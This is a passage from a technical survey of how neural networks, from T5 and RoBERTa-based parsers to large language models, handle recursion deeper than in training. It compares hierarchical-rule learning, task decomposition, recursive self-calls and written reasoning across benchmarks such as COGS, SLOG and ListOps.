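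When networks were trained on a mixture of simple and centre-embedded statements, some runs kept switching between the two rules even though their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed at 100%. Runs that settled used one rule for all the new questions. When the training data had only a few different sentence structures, networks tended to memorise them instead of learning either rule.

### Why the hierarchical rule doesn't guarantee greater depth

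Every new question in these experiments has a single clause inside its subject. The network has already copied statements with this structure, so the test requires it to apply a new operation to a familiar structure, but not to handle deeper recursion.

A rule that works for one embedded clause can fail for two. In "My yak that the newt that the zebras have amused hasn't noticed has waited", the auxiliaries are "have", "hasn't" and "has", and the correct question starts with "has". A network that had learned to skip one auxiliary whenever the subject contains a clause would get all the shallower questions right but move "hasn't" here. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that other rules could produce the right answers in their tests, though they found their models' choices matched either the linear or the hierarchical rule.

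T5 and BART reliably prefer hierarchical rules, yet they fail on most of the deeper sentences in COGS. They even score 0% on COGS sentences in which a prepositional phrase describes the subject, although they found the right object every time in the passive task, which has the same structure. This is probably partly because the passive task's training data include such subjects in sentences to be copied, while the COGS training data leave them out. The passive score also depends on only one word of the output.

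The multiset parser has the same weakness with subjects. It gets most sentences like "The cake on the table burned" wrong, even though RoBERTa must have processed a huge number of them in ordinary text. If RoBERTa gave the parser a reliable tree, "burned" should be easy to connect with "cake". Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes on large language models also have trouble with this structure and are often misled by the noun next to the verb.

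### Teaching T5 to use syntax

A model may encode syntactic trees but be unable to use them for a new task. This possibility motivated the extra pretraining in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*. Lindemann, Koller and Titov ran an automatic parser on 2.1 million sentences and used the trees to create training examples for T5. Each example pairs a sentence with instructions, such as "put brackets around objects" or "swap subjects with the rest of the clause". For "Mary saw a cat", bracketing the object gives "Mary saw ( obj a cat )". T5 doesn't receive the tree, so it has to identify the object itself.

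For a new task, trainable vectors take the place of the instructions, so that the model can learn which of its practised operations to apply. The researchers compared this model with the original T5, with a T5 that had practised writing out dependency trees, and with a simpler version that applied the same operation to every link in a sentence. The table shows accuracy in percent on the deeper sentences of SLOG:

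| Model | Clauses | Prepositional phrases | Centre embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 8.9 |
| Practice in writing trees | 50.9 | 70.8 | 11.5 |
| Same operation for every link | 73.0 | 78.5 | 22.7 |
| Different operations | 74.5 | 87.3 | 17.3 |

Even the original T5 scores far higher here than in the earlier SLOG comparison. The logical forms in this version contain no variables, and the researchers used about a tenth of the test data to choose each model's settings. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

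Training T5 to write trees helped a little with clauses and centre embedding but made its performance on prepositional phrases slightly worse. Training it to use the trees helped much more. This supports the view that T5's main problem is applying syntactic information, since a model that can write out the tree still fails on most sentences with centre embedding.

Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with deep nesting, since the 2.1 million sentences used for the extra pretraining include nested clauses and phrases, possibly at some of the depths in the test. Centre embedding is a cleaner case, because the researchers found no more than one level of it in these sentences. The improvement there suggests that practice with shallow sentences carries over somewhat to deeper ones, though more than three quarters of the answers were still wrong.

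The extra pretraining also reduced accuracy from 81% to 48% on sentences where a question or relative clause leaves a gap in an unfamiliar position. A stronger preference for certain structures can make others harder to learn.

Some of the model's attention heads, the units that compute attention within a layer, consistently connect a word with the instruction for its grammatical role. When the model processes an object, for example, one head in the tenth layer focuses on the instruction for objects. After the model was trained on new artificial tasks, blocking the relevant heads lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads of this kind lowered it by less than one point.

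This is direct evidence, which no probe can provide, that the model uses information about grammatical roles. It doesn't show that the model uses a complete tree, because each head needs to recognise only one kind of link. Before this further training, blocking the heads that link nouns to the phrases describing them made no difference. Recursion with prepositional phrases depends on these links, so the model must handle them in some other way.

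### Does pretraining explain the parser's success?

Some indirect evidence suggests that pretraining helps models without trees handle deeper recursion. Lindemann and colleagues list results for Dangle, a transformer that processes the sentence and the unfinished output again at every step. With pretraining, its accuracy on COGS rose from 14% to 25% on deeper clauses and from 14% to 35% on deeper prepositional phrases. These gains are far smaller than the difference between Dangle and the multiset parser.

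An encoder can also learn a good deal of structure without pretraining. The small tagging model by Ontañón and colleagues did so from COGS alone, though it handled deeper prepositional phrases much better than deeper clauses.

Ordinary text rarely has more than five levels of nesting. Even if RoBERTa's experience with such text let the parser get every sentence right up to depth 5, the parser's overall score of 79% on clauses would mean that it also got 70% of the sentences at depths 6 to 12 right, assuming all depths are equally common. RoBERTa's familiarity with moderately deep sentences can't account for this, so whatever it contributes has to work at depths it has seldom or never processed.

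The parser may not need a full tree for that. To tag "knew" correctly, it needs only the link to "said", which spans three words no matter how many clauses follow. RoBERTa could supply many such local links without representing how deep the whole sentence is. This would also fit the probe results, which are best for words close together.

Lindemann and colleagues did not train a version without RoBERTa on COGS, and their runs without it on other data don't test deeper nesting. To settle the matter, one could train the parser on COGS with different encoders and leave everything else the same:

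- An encoder trained only on COGS. It should use distances between words instead of fixed positions, so that late positions don't cause errors of their own.
- An encoder with RoBERTa's design, pretrained on text in which the words of every sentence are shuffled. It would learn about words and late positions but very little about syntax.
- The normal RoBERTa, with the part of each vector that a structural probe uses removed. For comparison, another version should lose an equally large random part. The encoder's weights would have to stay fixed afterwards, since further training could restore the missing information.

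All versions should first reach similar accuracy at depths 0 to 2. The researchers would then compare them at each depth from 3 to 12.

If the encoder trained only on COGS did about as well as RoBERTa, pretraining could not explain the parser's success. The encoder might still have become tree-like, as Murty and colleagues' encoders did, so it would need the same removal test. If only the normal RoBERTa worked, and removing the part the probe uses did far more damage than removing a random part, an implicit tree would be the most likely explanation. If the encoder trained on shuffled text also handled the deeper sentences, trained word and position vectors would explain RoBERTa's contribution, rather than syntax learned in pretraining.

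## Can writing out intermediate steps take the place of a tree?

A model that writes text can evaluate a nested expression one list at a time and write out what is left after each step:

```
[MAX 2 [MIN 8 5] [SM 7 [MED 1 4 6]]]
[MAX 2 5 [SM 7 [MED 1 4 6]]]
[MAX 2 5 [SM 7 4]]
[MAX 2 5 1]
5
```

To write each new line, the model has to find a list that contains only digits, replace it with its value and copy the rest. A deeper expression takes more lines, but every list the model evaluates has depth 1, and even shallow training examples contain plenty of those.

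The text also stores unfinished work, such as the MAX and SM lists while the model works on MED, so the network doesn't have to keep them in a hidden state. Written symbols are exact, like the rounded values in the bracket-counting network, so small distortions can't build up from line to line, though writing out the steps doesn't correct a wrong digit.

The model still has to read and copy an expression that is deeper, and usually longer, than those in training. Copying also takes a lot of text. A chain of 50 operators has 151 symbols, and the lines of its evaluation total almost 3,900.

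### Locate and replace

Zhiyuan He, whose tests of GPT-2 tried to separate depth from length, divided this work between two GPT-2 networks. The expressions are in postfix notation, where + stands for OR, * for AND and − for NOT. Take `11+10*-0*1*+`, which has depth 5. Each pass has four steps:

1. The first network, the locator, marks the end of every operation whose arguments are all known, here `11+` and `10*`.
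2. A program cuts the string after each mark, which gives `11+`, `10*` and `-0*1*+`.
3. The second network, the replacer, rewrites each piece with the finished operation replaced by its value. The pieces become `1`, `0` and `-0*1*+`.
4. The program joins them into `10-0*1*+`, which has depth 4.

Further passes give `110*1*+`, `101*+`, `10+` and finally `1`. The replacer reads each piece backwards, so that the operation it has to evaluate comes first.

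Zhiyuan He trained the networks on expressions up to depth 5 and tested them up to depth 12, on Boolean logic, truth tables and arithmetic with three-digit numbers. On all three tasks, the loop's accuracy fell more slowly than that of a GPT-2 network that gave the answer directly. The direct network's accuracy on arithmetic was close to 0% at depth 8. On Boolean expressions of depth 12, the loop scored 66.7% and the direct network 51.8%, where guessing scores 50%.

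If a failed evaluation still gives the right answer half the time, a score of 66.7% means that the loop properly solved only about a third of these expressions. Over twelve passes, that corresponds to a success rate of about 91% per pass, so the networks were not reliable enough even at these simple steps.

Part of the reason may be that the networks had to handle inputs of unfamiliar lengths. In a separate test on inputs of length 20, the position encoding that Zhiyuan He chose for the locator gave 96% accuracy. An encoding that counts positions from the right-hand end gave 99.9%, but it is inefficient for a network that writes one symbol at a time. Dividing the work into locating and replacing also mattered, since accuracy fell to zero by depth 8 when Zhiyuan He kept the loop but removed those separate steps.

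The designer supplied the decomposition by deciding that the locator should mark finished operations and that a program should cut and join the string. This built in the strategy of working from the inside outwards, so the locator only had to learn to recognise finished operations.

### Splitting a task into separate calls

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a network can resolve in one go before it needs to split the task. They used their nested plans, in which the network outputs the type of subgoal that ends at each closing bracket. A small example is `(a (b (c (d )d )c )b )a`.

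They trained 120 networks with 2 to 12 layers on plans up to depth 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then measured the greatest depth at which each network solved at least half the plans in a single call. Networks trained to depth 2 reached depth 2, those trained to depth 4 reached 4 to 5, those trained to depth 6 reached 6 to 9, and those trained to depth 8 reached 9 to 12. The number of layers, width and position encoding made little difference.

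A program split deeper plans into calls within the training depth. With calls of depth 2, the plan above becomes `(a (b )b )a`, `(b (c )c )b` and `(c (d )d )c`, which the network reads separately. Among the 114 networks whose designs had reliably learned their training depths, splitting gave an average success rate of at least 98.7% on plans too deep for one call, while a single call solved at most 4% of them. The tests went up to depth 40 for the networks trained to depth 8. Deeper training still helped by reducing the calls per plan, from about 21 for networks trained to depth 2 to fewer than 5 for those trained to depth 8.

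The program used the brackets to find the splits, so it supplied the tree. The task is also unusually easy to split, because no call depends on the result of another.

A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues did require the calls to pass on results. They gave eleven language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a list of short functions such as these:

```
lamp(x) = x + 2
door(x) = lamp(x) + 3
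bell(x) = door(x) + 1
```

The model had to give the value of bell(4), which is 10. It could write at most eight tokens, so it had no room to write out its reasoning. The prompt had the same number of lines at every depth, with comments filling the unused ones.

Accuracy in a single call was 88% to 100% for one function, but at most 52% for a chain of four and 15% for a chain of eight. Adding the order of the function calls to the prompt changed accuracy by no more than 9 percentage points on average. As with BART on COGS, giving the model the structure helped little when it still had to do all the steps at once.

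When a program instead asked for one function at a time and inserted each result into the next prompt, eight of the models scored between 43% and 99% on chains of eight functions. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, got 70% of chains of 24 functions right, or about 98.5% accuracy per call. The other three models, all from the OLMo-2 family, scored only 4% to 6% on chains of eight. Splitting a task can't help much if a model often gets single steps wrong.

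Larger steps led to lower scores. Four models could solve chains of two or three functions at least 80% of the time, but when each call covered that many functions, they scored 24% to 51% on chains of eight. Each model scored higher with one function per call.

### When writing every value is not enough

In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) trained a masked diffusion model to write the value of every operation in a ListOps expression, and it still failed one level beyond its training depth. This kind of network learns to fill in hidden symbols in any order instead of writing from left to right, and it usually starts with the symbol it is most confident about.

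For the worked expression, the correct output is `5 4 1 5`, the values of MIN, MED, SM and MAX. Each operation's value comes after those of its arguments. An answer counts as correct only if all the values are right. Kim and No trained the network on 200,000 expressions of depth 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy in percent for two orders of filling in the values:

| Order | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 | Depth 7 |
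|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 99.6 | 99.6 | 33.0 | 1.3 |
| Innermost operations first | 99.8 | 99.6 | 33.0 | 1.7 |

Two other training methods, which favour the symbols the network finds easy, gave only 18% to 23% at depth 6.

The order of writing can matter a great deal on other tasks. A network trained with one of these methods to add 32-digit numbers got 91% of sums right among those where a carry could depend on a run of at least 28 columns. The same network got all of those sums right when it had to fill in the digits from right to left, as people do on paper. On ListOps, the corresponding order made almost no difference, even though a program had worked it out from the correct tree.

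A more likely explanation is that the written values never replace the lists they came from. They save the network from recomputing those lists, but it still has to find each operator's arguments from the brackets of the full expression, which at test time is deeper than any in training. To compute MAX, for example, it has to identify the arguments as the 2 in the expression, the first written value and the third written value. In the line-by-line reduction, the same step starts from [MAX 2 5 1], where the arguments are next to their operator.

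Other differences probably contribute. Deeper expressions tend to be longer, so they may use positions on which the network had little or no training, and the network usually has more values to get right. Training the same network to write shortened expressions instead of lists of values would show how much of the failure comes from the format.

### One long text or separate contexts

In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes its steps in sequence and has access to all the earlier ones at every point. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares this with a model that calls itself. Given the worked expression, such a model can make a call containing only [MIN 8 5], and a fresh copy of the same network returns 5. A second call receives [SM 7 [MED 1 4 6]], makes a further call for the MED list, and returns 1. The first copy receives only the returned values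 and computes the maximum of 2, 5 and 1.

Both models were six-layer transformers that learned from the same evaluations of nested functions. In one test, the training calculations had at most 595 symbols when written as a single text. The table shows accuracy in percent on longer ones:

| Length compared with the training limit | 1–1.25 times | 1.25–1.5 | 1.5–2 | 2–2.5 | 3–5 | Over 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
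| One text | 79.0 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| Separate contexts | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 76.4 |

In the depth test, training covered calls nested up to ten deep. The self-calling model, which used separate contexts, stayed accurate beyond that depth, unlike the model that used a single text. None of the self-calling model's contexts in this test was longer than those in training.

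Position encoding may explain part of the gap between the two models when they are compared by length, because the model with one text soon reaches positions it never used in training, while the model with separate contexts mostly avoids them.

A further experiment avoids this problem by keeping the calculations similar and changing only which shortcuts work. A function deep inside the expression returns *z*, and the outer functions compute *z*⁴ modulo 10 and add a number *y*. In training, *y* always makes the final answer equal *z*. The model with one text has *z* in that text and can copy it. The outermost copy of the self-calling model receives only *z*⁴ modulo 10, which does not determine *z*.

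Both models got all new examples right as long as the shortcut worked. When *y* was chosen freely, the model with one text fell to 7% accuracy and answered *z* 92.7% of the time. The model with separate contexts scored 87.3%.

The paper also proves that a transformer reading the whole text can simulate one with separate contexts, using a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. The whole-text model can therefore represent the right rule, but it also has access to information that makes a wrong rule easier to learn. Separate contexts hide that information, which provides an inductive bias.

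The decomposition in these experiments comes from the training data, in which a program had already divided each calculation into calls. The trained network could still answer directly without making a call. Its design, like that of a network with a stack, makes tree-like computation easy but doesn't require it.

In theory, such calls can save a lot of space. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved that a self-calling transformer with a context of length *S* can solve every problem that takes up to 2^*O(S)* steps, provided *S* is at least the length of the input and calls can nest without limit. A model that keeps everything in one text would need an exponentially long text. Regularly summarising the text saves space but limits the model to problems that need memory at most proportional to *S*.

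The proof shows that a suitable decomposition always exists, but a model still has to learn it. Yang, Srebro and Li trained a small transformer to evaluate Go positions on a 4×4 board, using example calls generated with an exact solver. The resulting model handled longer searches better than a chain-of-thought model did.

### Letting the model choose the steps

A prompt can ask a language model to split an English sentence into parts itself by following a parse. "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced" becomes three short tasks, each with at most one level of nesting. The model first translates "the cat danced", then "Noah knew that" followed by a placeholder for the first result, and finally "Emma said that" followed by a placeholder for the second.

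In this approach, the network writes down a tree instead of having one built in. A person chooses to split sentences along a parse and writes the examples in the prompt, but the model has to parse each new sentence itself. If it splits a deeply nested sentence in the wrong place, the resulting meaning will be wrong even if it translates each part correctly.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave more of the decision to the model. They store the input as a variable in a Python environment and give the model only the input's length, a short excerpt and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code that examines the input, divides it and calls a language model on the pieces, possibly inside a loop. The instructions describe this option but don't specify where to divide the input.

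On a task that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 on its own scored 0.1 out of 100. With code but no calls to other models, it scored 43.9. Allowing calls nested one, two and three deep raised the score to 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0. But on questions about large collections of code, the score rose from 58 without calls to 66 with two levels of calls, then fell back to 58 with three.

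These tests use long inputs rather than deeply nested ones, so they don't measure depth generalisation. They do show that a large model can choose a useful decomposition without examples of the correct one for each input.

A model can also use code to avoid handling the recursion itself. If it passes a nested arithmetic expression to Python, the interpreter builds an explicit tree and evaluates it. The model still has to copy the expression correctly.

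### Large models on deeply nested sentences and problems

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested large language models on sentences with one to six levels of centre embedding. For example, "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has two levels. Half of the sentences describe plausible events and half describe implausible ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. A model can often identify who did what in a plausible sentence from plausibility alone, without working out the sentence's structure, but in an implausible sentence plausibility is misleading.

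The table shows the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in percent, on questions such as "What did the dog do?" and "Who chased the cat?" "With reasoning" means that the model wrote out its thoughts before answering:

| Levels of embedding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible, no reasoning | 99.2 | 88.4 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| Plausible, with reasoning | 100 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 94.6 |
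| Implausible, no reasoning | 95.4 | 81.8 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| Implausible, with reasoning | 99.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 91.9 |

When the model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy barely fell between two and six levels of nesting, even on implausible sentences. Without written reasoning, it relied increasingly on plausibility as the nesting deepened. The depth of nesting in such a model's training data is unknown, but sentences with several levels of centre embedding are very rare in ordinary text.

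Written reasoning did not always help. On questions that included counting the people or things in a sentence, it lowered Claude's accuracy on implausible sentences with one level of nesting from 95.0% to 82.5%. Models sometimes reached the correct count in their reasoning and then gave a different answer. On questions about chains of events, written reasoning raised accuracy at six levels from below 20% to about 60%. These questions are difficult for reasons besides nesting, since Claude got only about half of them right at one level without reasoning.

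The models in this study date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Tests published in 2026 use other kinds of nesting. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tests a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without written reasoning, and groups the results on programming problems by how deeply the code is nested. Without reasoning, accuracy was 28.6% at depth 1, 17.7% at depths 2 to 3, and 0% at depths 4 to 6. With reasoning, it was 95.2%, 83.2% and 86.2% at the same depths.

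The pattern was similar on mathematics problems grouped by number of equations. Accuracy without reasoning fell from 45.5% for problems with one equation to 15.4% for those with at least seven. With reasoning, it stayed between 82% and 88%, and the average answer grew from 558 to 839 tokens. The number of equations is only a rough measure of depth, because the equations in a problem may not depend on one another.

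A test that cuts off a model's written steps can make the model look worse than it is. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) describes such a case with logic problems of depth 5. GPT-4o scored 98% on problems with the familiar operator XOR but only 44% on problems with an invented operator, ZENT. The unfamiliar operator led GPT-4o to write longer explanations, which often exceeded the 256-token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, its score on ZENT rose to 100%.

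Newer models that write out their reasoning can still lose accuracy as nesting increases. *CombEval* (2026) tests language models on counting problems in which each operation uses the result of the previous one, with 300 problems at each depth from 1 to 4. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash held up better than other models, but their accuracy also fell with depth. Each added level also adds an operation, so the decline may come from having more steps that can go wrong rather than from nesting itself.
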